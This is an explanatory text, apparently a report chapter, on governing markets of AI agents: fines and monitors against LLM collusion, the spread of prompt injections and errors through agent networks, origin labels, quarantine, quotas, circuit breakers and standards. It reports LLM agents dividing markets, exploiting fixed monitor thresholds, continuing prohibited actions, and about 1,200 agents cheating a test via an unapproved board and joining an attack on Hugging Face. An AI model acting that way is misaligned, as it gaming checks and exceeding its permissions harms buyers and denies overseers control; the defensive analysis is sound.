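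Built-in constraints work well for malformed messages, but a bid that the buyer can't afford may look perfectly valid, so a simulated fish auction added penalties. *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, by Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues, describes an auctioneer that calls falling prices until a buyer bids. In their sample tournament, a buyer without enough credit pays a fine of a quarter of the price, and the auctioneer starts again at a price 25% higher. A buyer that bids 1,000 with a credit of 500 therefore loses 250. A buyer that makes the same bid with a credit of 200 can't pay the fine, so the auction house expels it.

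Garcia-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2005), in *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions*, developed a language for writing rules that agents can break and the penalties for breaking them. One of their rules takes ten credits from an agent that misses a delivery deadline. They thought AMELI, which Rodríguez-Aguilar had also worked on, restricted agents too much by imposing actions on them. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, also objected that most such systems constrained behaviour directly, which severely limited agents' autonomy.

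*Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) applies the approach to fish auctions on the Mediterranean coast. The system lets buyers' agents bid in several auction houses at once, alongside the human buyers in the room. A monitoring tool records every message, including those the rules reject. But Arcos and colleagues note that an institution disregards whatever happens outside it. If two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, every message their agents send will still be valid, so the auction house needs a rule about auction results to catch them.

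### Penalties for dividing a market

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested rules about results in their *Institutional AI* experiment. They used Lin and colleagues' two-product market, in which each firm had tended to give up the product that cost it more to make. The system that governs the market has four main parts:

1. The governance graph is a published list of each firm's possible statuses and the permitted moves between them. A firm can go from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and there are routes back to active. The graph is fixed before the first round.
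2. The Oracle turns market evidence into cases. It is ordinary code with fixed thresholds, and it looks for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
3. The Controller applies the penalties. A published program decides which change of status a case calls for, and the Controller checks that the graph permits it before it issues a warning, collects a fine or suspends the firm.
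4. The log records each case and each penalty. The software can add entries but not alter them, and a hash in each entry identifies the version of the rules in force.

Fines rise from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm gets a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one step. Before each decision, each agent reads a notice with its own firm's status, the other firm's status and advice to make both products.

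Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regime with two others. In one, the agents had no rules. In the other, their prompts prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting supply, and included a remark that somebody might monitor them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings.

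The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe) using two measures, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms split the product's market equally and 1 if one firm makes all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, calculated as the standard deviation of those amounts divided by their mean.

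Some unevenness is normal because each firm makes one product more cheaply than the other. With Lin and colleagues' costs and demand, two competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, giving a concentration of 0.54. The tiers therefore count only the excess above the competitive level. Any excess puts a run in tier 1. A run reaches tier 4 if concentration is more than 80% above the competitive level, if specialisation is more than 150% above it, or if concentration is more than 50% above and specialisation more than 100% above. If each firm gave up one product entirely, concentration would be 86% above the competitive level, which is enough for tier 4.

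| Tier | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 10 runs | 10 runs | 43 runs |
| 2 (moderate) | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 (strong) | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| 4 (severe) | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% with enforced rules. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. It lowered the average collusion tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Prohibitions may work better in other settings, since Garra found that telling two agents about monitoring lowered their prices somewhat.

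Enforced rules reduced the average tier in all six pairings. Runs of the same pairing resemble one another, so the six pairings are a fairer sample than the 90 runs. If the rules made no difference, the average tier would move in the same direction in all six pairings only 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time.

The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, its first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The agents mostly changed their behavior after receiving a warning or penalty, so a regulator that took months to open a case might get much weaker results.

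### A cartel that the Oracle would miss

The Oracle looked for concentration and specialisation, firms received notices to diversify, and the tiers measured the same two things. The experiment shows that firms changed the behaviour they were fined for. It gives less evidence that buyers benefited, because the main results don't include the prices buyers paid. The firms' combined profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that drop.

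The design also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Agents under the enforced rules received new feedback and specific advice every round, while the written prohibition never changed. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used trial runs in the same market to choose the size of the fines and credits, although they fixed them before collecting the final results.

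Whether an auditor can detect collusion depends on its type, as the spring-water cartel shows. Each firm brings 3 crates when they collude and 4 when they compete. Each has half the market either way, so concentration stays at 0.5, and with only one product, neither firm can specialise. The two firms' outputs also match each other in both cases, so the Oracle's test for similar output would flag both cases or neither. To catch this cartel, the auditor would have to know that the competitive total is 8 crates, which requires knowing the firms' costs and the buyers' demand.

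Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new entrants, and that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. For example, a firm could hold 77% of its cheaper product and still pass the concentration test for recovery. They suggest testing three or more firms and letting them communicate. The models were also small and fast, well behind the best of late 2026. Stronger agents might respond to fines more reliably or find ways around the thresholds.

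The experiment is good evidence that language models respond to penalties for a visible pattern, even where a written prohibition fails. A marketplace operator can't use it to predict how far collusion would fall in their own market, because that depends on whether they can recognise the pattern.

### How large a fine has to be

To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty times its size must at least equal the extra profit from colluding, as with the two shops that divided a city. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as pS ≥ Δπ. Colluding earns each spring-water firm an extra 2 a day, so if an auditor has a 5% chance of catching the firms on any day, the fine must be at least 40.

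A smaller fine can still break up a cartel by making it less stable. Without fines, the firms could collude if δ, the value today of 1 earned tomorrow, was at least 0.53. Let x be the expected fine per day, which is the chance of detection times the fine, and assume that a firm that breaks the bargain escapes it. Colluding is then worth (18 − x)/(1 − δ). Cheating is still worth 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ), so collusion can hold only if

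δ ≥ (2.25 + x) / 4.25.

| Expected fine per day (x) | Lowest δ at which collusion can hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 |

At x = 2, colluding earns no more than competing, so no amount of patience makes it worthwhile. Firms with a δ of 0.9 stop colluding once x exceeds about 1.58. An auditor with a 5% chance of detecting collusion could therefore deter these firms with a fine of 32 instead of 40.

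When detection is rare, fines have to be much larger than those in the *Institutional AI* experiment. The lowest rate there, 35% of a round's profit, would cost a colluding spring-water firm 6.3. For an expected fine of 2, the auditor would need a 32% chance of catching the firm each day. The Oracle could rely on small fines because it saw every firm's output in every round. If the auditor had only a 1% chance, it would have to fine each firm 200, more than 11 days of collusive profit.

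An earlier experiment built the fine into the agents' training. Idowu and colleagues recount that Chica and colleagues (2024) studied simple learning programs that set prices for competing platforms, each of which had to attract two groups, such as buyers and sellers. Without intervention, the programs learned to collude. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the payoff a program learned to expect whenever its price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

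Such a penalty discourages sellers from being the first to raise prices, but it would miss sellers that all charged the same high price, because none of them would exceed the average. The penalty also has to apply while the programs are learning. A marketplace can't retrain a language model that belongs to someone else, so it has to fine the principal and rely on the principal to change the agent.

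A company may treat fines as a cost of doing business, so human regulators sometimes penalise its managers as well. Idowu and colleagues report that an Australian court fined the waste company Bingo Industries AU$30 million and another, Aussie Skips, AU$3.5 million for agreeing to raise prices. The court also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing companies for five years.

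### Suspending one of two sellers

A marketplace can penalize an agent by excluding it instead of collecting money. Idowu and colleagues distinguish three degrees of exclusion: confining the agent to low-value deals under closer scrutiny, removing it for a fixed period, and banning it permanently. The World Bank similarly barred the contractor Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud.

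Exclusion can backfire in a small market. If the auditor suspends one of the two spring-water firms, the other becomes a monopolist and earns the most by bringing 6 crates. The price is then 6, so buyers get the same quantity at the same price as under the cartel. The remaining firm earns 36 a day, twice what it earned by colluding. Suspending both firms would leave buyers with no water. Exclusion is better suited to markets with many sellers, but even there a ban achieves little if the operator can return with a renamed copy of its agent.

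A marketplace can avoid this problem by letting an agent keep selling but restricting what it can do. Idowu and colleagues list measures such as closing the agent's communication channels, removing its access to shared memory or tools, and limiting how far ahead it can plan. A marketplace might give an offender's agent only summaries of past prices and let it change its own price just once a week. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, similar limits on all sellers lowered prices. Used as a penalty, the limits would apply only to the offender, so honest sellers would keep the information that helps them compete. However, the restricted seller would also respond more slowly when its costs fall or a rival runs out of stock.

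### Immunity for the first to report

The formula for collusion under fines assumed that a firm that cheats on the cartel escapes the fine. If the firm had to pay too on the day it cheated, the lowest δ that sustains collusion at x = 1 would be 0.69 instead of 0.76. Exempting cheaters from the fine therefore makes the cartel harder to sustain.

Competition authorities go further and reward firms that confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices, as Idowu and colleagues recount. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended partly on how early they cooperated.

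If an auditor investigates the spring-water firms and both keep quiet, there is a 50% chance that the auditor will find enough evidence to fine each of them 40, so each pays 20 on average. If only one reports, it pays nothing and the other pays 40. If both report at once, the auditor draws lots for immunity, and each again pays 20 on average. Reporting therefore reduces a firm's expected fine by 20 whatever the other does.

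But two silent firms also have a 50% chance of keeping their bargain. With a δ of 0.9, the bargain is worth 20 more than competing (2 a day, discounted), so the chance of keeping it is worth 10, too little to outweigh the fine. With a δ of 0.99, the bargain is worth 200 more, and a firm that trusts the other to keep quiet does better by keeping quiet too. Agents that change prices many times a day tend to have a δ close to 1, so leniency for them would have to come with much larger fines.

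Idowu and colleagues propose giving immunity to the first agent that breaks a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. They expect this to be particularly effective against tacit collusion. That seems optimistic, because agents that never exchanged a message have little to hand over except public prices and their own notes. A principal that profits from collusion can also delete the notes or instruct its agent never to report. And two copies of the same model may well make the same choice, so both could stay silent.

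The rules would also have to prevent abuse. If immunity were unlimited, a firm could collude, report its partner and start again with another. A dishonest firm might also accuse an innocent rival to get it fined. Granting immunity only once, and only for evidence that the auditor can check, would limit both abuses. Idowu and colleagues also suggest separate whistleblower agents, which would have no share in the cartel's profits but would need access to records that the colluding firms would prefer to hide.

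### Blame, mistakes and useful agreements

Idowu and colleagues consider attribution the main difficulty with sanctions. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who agreed to it, but nobody can reliably say which part of a model's training led it to hold back output. The agents may have hidden messages in ordinary text or just stumbled on a profitable pattern. Fining the company that deployed an agent may seem unfair, since the company never asked for collusion.

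One reply is that the operator doesn't need to explain the model. A car's owner can be fined on the evidence of a speed camera without anyone establishing why the driver was speeding. The Oracle likewise uses only output and market shares. The principal chose the agent, keeps its profits and is best placed to replace it. This argument is convincing for warnings and modest fines, but permanent bans and personal penalties should require evidence about what people knew or intended.

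Judging by results doesn't settle which firm is to blame. In one run of the *Institutional AI* experiment, a firm was losing 100% of its profits to fines while its only rival had a clear status. This difference in treatment may have been right if the rival had gone back to making both products. But a firm can also come to dominate a product because its rival stopped making it, and concentration looks the same in both cases. A firm fined because its rival withdrew can use the log to see which pattern triggered the fine and to show that its own output never changed.

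False accusations weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less reason to compete. Suppose the auditor fines colluding spring-water firms on 5% of days and competing ones on 2%. Competing saves a firm an average of only 3% of the fine per day, so to outweigh the extra 2 a day from colluding, the fine must be about 67, rather than the 40 that would be enough if competing firms were never fined. Firms that compete honestly would lose an average of 1.33 of the 16 they earn each day.

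Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the Oracle's thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some collusion early on. The first penalty is a warning, and firms can regain good standing. The system also refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. These protections are sensible, but the experiment didn't measure how often the Oracle opened cases against firms that weren't colluding. Researchers could measure this by running the Oracle on programs written to compete and counting the cases it opens.

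Penalties may also deter useful cooperation, as Idowu and colleagues warn. If two rival couriers divide a city and cut their fees, each has the whole market in its half, which is the pattern the Oracle is built to detect. A marketplace could let the couriers register their agreement in advance and keep it while their fees stay below the earlier level. The marketplace can also apply Shoham and Tennenholtz's test before prohibiting divided territories, by listing the arrangements honest firms will need, including shared delivery routes, and checking that the rule still leaves a permitted way to reach each one.

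## Stopping the spread of errors and the overuse of shared resources

Some failures in a network of agents happen without anyone breaking a rule, so there is nobody to fine. A mistake can pass through a dozen agents that each do their job properly, and agents that each take a modest amount of a shared resource can together exhaust it.

Suppose a driver misreads a sign, and a courier's agent adds "Mill Lane closed to lorries until March" to the shared list of blocked entrances. Other couriers' agents read the list and pass the closure on to their customers' agents, which pass it on to their suppliers. By evening twenty firms have the closure on record, most of them because another agent reported it. When firms used incompatible software, somebody had to retype such a message and might have questioned it. A shared protocol removes that step, so the error arrives in a valid format from an authenticated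 sender without anyone having to read it.

Every agent in this chain responds correctly to what it reads. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) compares such cases to a fabricated citation that lawyers repeat in good faith. Repetition makes the problem worse because twenty records of the same claim look like twenty confirmations. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists mistaking repetition for confirmation among the causes of such cascades, along with agents storing unverified claims and reusing them later.

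A malicious instruction can take the same route, but it spreads only if the agents that receive it also pass it on.

### Above and below one

Suppose each affected agent sends the instruction to six others, and 30% of them pass it on. Each affected agent then affects 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 more on average, so the tenth round alone adds about 357. If every agent has a filter that stops half the copies, the average falls to 0.9 and the spread dies out after reaching about ten agents, including the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10).

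Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, and the threshold is 1. The filter in the example barely works, since it has to stop more than 44% of copies to keep the average below 1. A filter that stopped three quarters would lower the average to 0.45 and the total from ten agents to fewer than two.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to unsafe behaviour. It calculates the number of contacts by multiplying how often an affected agent passes material on by how long it stays affected. An agent that writes to two others an hour for three hours reaches six. If its operator cuts it off after one hour, it reaches two, and the average is 0.6 without any filter.

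The calculation assumes that every affected agent writes to six agents the instruction hasn't reached before, that each has the same independent chance of passing it on, and that the copies stay intact. In a closed group of 50 agents, growth would slow as more messages went to agents already affected. Even with an average of 1.8, the spread has about a 19% chance of dying out by itself, so one or two harmless incidents don't prove that a network is safe.

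### Shared models and busy hubs

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If all the agents run on one model with similar instructions, an injection that works on one will probably work on nearly all of them. The 30% may then mean that three in ten injections work on every agent and the rest work on none. An attacker can test several and send one that works. Each compromised agent then compromises an average of 6 others instead of 1.8, and a filter that stops half the copies only lowers this to 3. A filter that runs on the same model might also miss the very instructions that the agents obey.

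If half the agents ran on a different model that ignored this injection, the average would be 3 without the filter and 1.5 with it. Diversity helps, but it isn't enough here. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study covered ordinary errors, not injections, but it suggests that a model from one company is an imperfect check on a model from another.

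A network with an average of six contacts per agent can also include a few agents or tools with thousands. If 5,000 agents read from one popular server and only 1% pass on what it sends them, 50 agents still spread it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* notes that in networks with such hubs, the pass-on rate needed for an infection to persist falls towards zero. Lotfi and Karim describe a software package for sending email through MCP that behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until one added line began copying every outgoing email to an attacker. The compromised package reached hundreds of organisations before its removal, without any agent having to pass anything on.

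Removing links between agents slows the spread of errors, but it also removes chances to correct them, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still carrying useful information.

For false claims, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived a threshold that takes the shape of the network into account. A claim held by a few agents grows at first if

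βρ > δ.

Here β is the chance per round that an agent adopts the claim from another agent it reads, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The connectedness of the network, ρ, equals k if every agent reads k others. (In general it is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom.)

In teams where agents talked directly to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, about 60 times δ. In their fitted model, the claim reached between 82% and 100% of the team across four team structures. Their estimates of δ never exceeded 0.025, which means that agents almost never corrected the error by themselves.

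In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because a claim can't return to an agent that has passed it on. The claim can't multiply, but it may still reach the last agent in the chain, which could be the one that signs the contract. *Contagion Networks* (2026) similarly found that when three agents picked up preferences from one another, the influence faded in a chain but reinforced itself when all three were connected.

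### From a simulated town to a real message board

Early experiments used simulated agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* describes a 2024 test called Agent Smith, in which a harmful image planted in one agent's memory spread through paired conversations to almost all of a population of up to one million. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and planted a self-copying instruction in one of them. The instruction reached all 10 agents after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in a larger town after about 11. Reaching five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, as one would expect when each newly affected agent starts spreading the instruction too.

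The infection kept spreading because the planted text made agents rate it as important, so they kept recalling it from memory. When the text didn't do this, agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out after three turns. In separate tests on teams with fixed roles, GPT-4o recognised attacks more often than the weaker GPT-3.5, but it was easier to infect because GPT-3.5 often garbled the instructions.

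Injection attempts then appeared on Moltbook, a public, Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that recorded 506 attempts there in 72 hours, including 60 duplicates posted by one account. The figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's checks to run spam and injection campaigns themselves, so not all the attempts came from agents acting alone.

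Wu and colleagues measured how readily an agent continues unsafe work it has inherited. They wrote 20 scenarios and gave each agent a record in which an earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, followed by the instruction "Continue". In the main tests of four models, agents took the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. When given the harmful request directly, they took the action less often than when they inherited the work, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model.

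An agent that rarely starts something harmful may therefore still continue something harmful that another agent started. If agents also passed on the work they continued, a 40% continuation rate would put the threshold for an outbreak at 2.5 contacts per agent. But the test measured only one hand-off, used artificial records, and ran each scenario once, so it doesn't show that an outbreak would follow.

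*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed a self-copying attack over up to five hops on an isolated test network. It found that the agent software's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but that none of the public deployments observed had the necessary controls switched on.

The largest known case involved no outside attacker. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym in July 2026. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had the same principal, which had meant to keep them apart. Wu and colleagues note that nobody has established how so many agents found the same board. They may have used a hidden channel, found the board independently or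 started from the same information.

### Keeping text from becoming a command

Lotfi and Karim trace many attacks on single agents to the lack of a reliable separation between data and instructions. A language model reads its principal's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and telling it to ignore instructions in the web page works only some of the time.

A safer design divides the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads untrusted text but has no tools and no permission to act. It can pass only fixed fields, such as a date and a time, to a second agent, which can book and pay but never sees the text. An instruction hidden in a carrier's notice may fool the first agent, but that agent can't pass the instruction on through a field that accepts only a delivery time.

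This is a built-in constraint, with the usual weaknesses. It lets a false delivery time through as easily as a true one, so it would not have stopped the Mill Lane error. Like other fixed formats, it also discards any information that doesn't fit its fields.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when an injection succeeds. An agent that can only ask for quotes can't spend money, whatever it reads. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four architectural defences cut the success rate of injections in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%, across 14 kinds of attack. If pass-on rates fell in the same proportion, the average of 1.8 in the earlier example would fall to about 0.24.

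### Labels that record where text came from

An origin label records the source of a piece of text and stays with it through every summary and hand-off. Security engineers call the technique taint tracing.

Labels do little if only the language model reads them. Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of each agent's message so that the next agent could distinguish it from a user's request, but this reduced successful attacks by only 5%. A second method, marking text with a special symbol, let 76% of attacks through. Using both methods stopped every attack in the test. That result deserves some caution, because marking alone had also seemed to stop every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted their attack to it.

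Labels are more useful if ordinary software enforces them. A shop's payment program could refuse to change a supplier's bank account whenever the request draws on text from outside the firm, even if the shop's agent has classified the change as genuine. But labels accumulate. A summary of ten messages inherits the labels of all ten, and before long nearly all the information an agent holds comes partly from outside. Someone then has to decide which checks, such as a phone call to the supplier, are enough to remove a label.

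Labels also help with honest mistakes. In the Mill Lane case, they would show that all twenty records came from one driver. Once the driver corrects the entry, the labels show which firms to notify, much as batch numbers do in a food recall. Xie and colleagues built a layer that traces where each claim came from as it passes through a team of agents, and intervenes when an error starts to spread. In at least 89% of runs, it kept the error from taking hold by the end. Between rival firms, though, a full record of who told whom would reveal customers and suppliers, so the labels need the same selective disclosure as delegation chains.

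### Approved channels and quarantine

A principal can restrict its agents to communication channels it monitors, but this works only if the network enforces the restriction. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups in which developers test agents side by side. In one, mini-SWE-agent, two agents in separate containers on the same machine could exchange data by default, although each was supposed to be working alone. Switching off the receiver's network access blocked the exchange. The same attempt failed in another system, Harbor, which gave each project its own network.

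When an agent becomes infected, its operator can quarantine it by cutting its connections, suspending its permissions and keeping its logs for investigators. The operator then restores the agent from a saved copy. The copy must date from before the agent first read the harmful text, or the restored memory will still contain the harmful instruction. Origin labels can show when the agent first read the text.

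Quarantine is slower between organisations. A shop can stop its own agents and block a carrier's, but it can't clean the memory of the carrier's agents or warn firms it has never dealt with. Reid and colleagues suggest that members of a shared network agree to report incidents to one another, and that registries should be able to withdraw a compromised tool and quickly notify every agent that uses it. A signature wouldn't have stopped the email package if the harmful release came from its usual publisher, but a quick withdrawal would have reduced the damage.

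Each of these measures also hinders legitimate work. Wu and colleagues cite research in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions also impaired collaboration.

### Five boats on a lake

Agents can overuse a shared resource even if no message spreads between them. Suppose five fishing firms let agents decide how much to catch each month from a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of the month double, up to that limit. If the lake starts full and each firm takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills, so the firms can keep catching this much indefinitely.

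If each boat takes 12 tonnes, only 40 remain, and they grow to 80. After the second month 20 remain, which grow to 40. In the third month the boats take all 40 and the lake is empty. Each firm has caught 32 tonnes in three months, compared with 30 for a cautious firm that could have kept fishing.

Each agent still has an incentive to take extra fish. A boat that takes 12 tonnes while the others take 10 each keeps the extra 2 tonnes, but all five boats share the resulting 4-tonne shortfall in next month's stock. An agent that holds back on its own leaves more for the others to take.

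GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), placed language models in shared-resource scenarios involving fisheries, pastures and pollution. According to Reid and colleagues, models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the result is a warning about the incentives, not a measure of how current agents behave. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may overlook sustainability simply because the task doesn't mention it.

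Digital resources can run out in the same way. A company might give its agents a daily pool of credits for a paid service, and a few busy agents might use them all by noon, leaving none for lighter users. Lotfi and Karim also warn of loops between agents that use up shared budgets. If two agents keep asking each other for clarification once a second, at 0.02 per exchange, they spend 72 an hour and accomplish nothing.

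### Quotas, prices and rationing

A quota caps what each user may take. On the lake, it would be 10 tonnes a boat. For a digital service, software can enforce the quota by refusing requests beyond it. Quotas should be assigned to principals rather than agents, because otherwise a firm could double its share by starting a second copy of its agent.

A price discourages overuse but permits it. If a tonne of fish sells for 100 and costs 40 to catch, each extra tonne earns 60. A levy of 70 on every tonne beyond the tenth turns that gain into a loss of 10. A firm with an urgent order at 150 can still pay the levy and earn 40 per tonne. The levy therefore lets firms with the most valuable orders keep fishing, but if many firms have urgent orders, they will still empty the lake. Tradable quotas combine a price with a fixed limit, because a firm can buy another firm's 2-tonne quota while the total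 stays at 50 tonnes.

Rationing spreads a limited supply over time or among users. The company with the daily credits could release them hour by hour, so no agent could use up the afternoon's share in the morning.

All three need somebody to check how much people take. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In the ones that lasted, users monitored one another or employed monitors who answered to them. They also used graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first breach and larger ones for repeated or serious breaches.

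Graduated sanctions suit agents well. If a boat with a 10-tonne quota lands 12 tonnes, the cause may be a faulty scale or a badly worded instruction. Taking the 2 extra tonnes off next month's quota corrects the mistake without ruining the firm, and it shows other firms that catches are monitored. The penalty can be small if detection is almost certain. A service can easily achieve this by counting the requests it receives, but water drawn from a reservoir has to be metered, because an agent's own report could be wrong or dishonest. However, Ostrom studied communities whose members knew one another, and agents that can return under a new name would have less to lose from a warning.

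An agreement to protect a lake also resembles a cartel. Five firms that agree to catch 50 tonnes of fish instead of 60 are restricting supply, just as the spring-water firms did, but without the agreement the lake would be empty in three months. An authority with evidence about the fish stock should set the total catch, because the sellers would have a reason to set it too low.

### Pausing the whole system

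Quotas limit each user, but agents can also cause trouble by acting at the same moment. Reid and colleagues imagine thousands of shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats, even though no single agent does anything unusual.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, temporarily erasing roughly $1 trillion in value. Reid and colleagues note that automated trading contributed. During the fall, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important share-index future for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The whole market also had a circuit breaker, but the fall of about 9% was too small to trigger it.

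Regulators then tightened the rules. Trading now generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate limits keep each share's price within a band around its recent average, and pause trading in that share if its price stays at the edge of the band.

The operator of a marketplace for agents would first have to choose what to measure. Counting each agent's actions would catch the two agents stuck in a loop but miss the shopping agents, which each switch supplier only once. To catch those, the operator needs a measure across all agents, such as the share of customers who switch within an hour. To catch a spreading instruction, the operator could count how many agents have acted on text with the same origin label.

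Reid and colleagues recommend hiding a circuit breaker's limit so that agents can't exploit it. Stock exchanges publish theirs, which lets traders plan but can make them rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker, which regulators suspended after it closed the market on two of its first four days. Many observers blamed such a rush. A marketplace could publish what it measures and what happens at each stage but vary the exact limit within a stated range. It could also slow trading first and halt it only if that fails. Reid and colleagues suggest a short compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which would slow these cycles before any breaker trips.

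How the system restarts should depend on why it stopped. After a panic, a timer may be enough, because traders use the pause to reconsider. A timer would be dangerous after an infection, because the instruction would still be in the agents' memories when they resumed. In that case, a named person at the marketplace should decide whether to restart, once each principal has confirmed that its agents are clean. Readmitting a few agents at a time would limit the damage if one of those confirmations is wrong. No single principal should be able to veto the restart, because a firm might profit from keeping its rivals offline.

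False alarms can make a breaker cost more than it saves. A breaker that checks the market every minute and trips wrongly once in 10,000 checks would cause about 53 false halts a year. If each costs traders 2,000, the annual cost is about 105,000, which is worth paying if the breaker also saves 250,000 a year by stopping real failures. If it tripped wrongly once in 1,000 checks, false alarms would cost over a million. Staff who see a false alarm every week may also begin to restart the system without investigating.

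An attacker who knows how to trip the circuit breaker can use it to shut down the market. Some work is also dangerous to interrupt, so a marketplace that halts new orders for water filters should still let a van finish delivering vaccine to a clinic.

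## Who writes the standards and who can enforce them

Quotas, circuit breakers and origin labels all need someone with the authority to impose them. Publishing a standard doesn't give anyone that authority, because developers can ignore a document they never agreed to follow.

### How an optional rule becomes binding

Most internet standards show how binding each rule is with capitalized words that the IETF defined in 1997. A developer who claims to follow a standard has to do everything marked MUST. The developer may skip something marked SHOULD only for a good reason and after weighing the consequences, and anything marked MAY is optional. Lotfi and Karim point out that A2A marks its security controls SHOULD or MAY. A carrier that never signs its Agent Card can therefore still follow the standard.

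A developer who skips a SHOULD decides whether the reason was good enough. Even a MUST is not enforceable until someone sets a consequence for breaking it.

A conformance test is often the first step. The tester's software acts as a client, sends prepared messages and compares the replies with what the standard requires. For example, it could send the same booking twice and count how many vans the carrier reserves. But the test covers only how the agent handles those messages on that day. It can confirm that an agent writes log entries in the right format, but not that the entries are true.

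Large platforms can go further and require others to follow a standard. The original email standards let a sender put any address in the "from" line. Engineers later published ways to verify the sender's domain, but for years many companies didn't use them. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require verification from bulk senders, who had to comply if they wanted their messages to arrive.

Contracts and purchasing rules can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice. Card companies make shops follow a security standard through the contracts under which shops accept cards. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products tested against a NIST standard, although NIST has no power to regulate the companies that make those products. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that NIST's voluntary work on agents may also influence procurement requirements and financial supervision.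 Legislators can also copy a private standard into law, as many US states and cities have done with the National Electrical Code.

### When skipping a safeguard is cheaper

Suppose a shop, a carrier and a van firm can each keep a signed log of what their agents do. One job in 100 ends in a dispute. Without complete records, a dispute costs the three firms a total of 60 to sort out, an average of 0.20 per firm per job. Complete records remove that cost, but a gap in any one log makes the other two useless. Keeping a log costs each firm 0.10 per job.

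If all three keep logs, each saves 0.10 a job. A firm that keeps one while another doesn't has spent 0.10 for nothing. If p is the chance that each of the other two keeps a log, then keeping one pays only when

0.20 × p² > 0.10,

which means that p must be above 71%. In a chain of five firms with the same costs and savings for each, p must be above 84%. Even if 80% of firms kept logs, only about a third of five-firm chains would have a complete record (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

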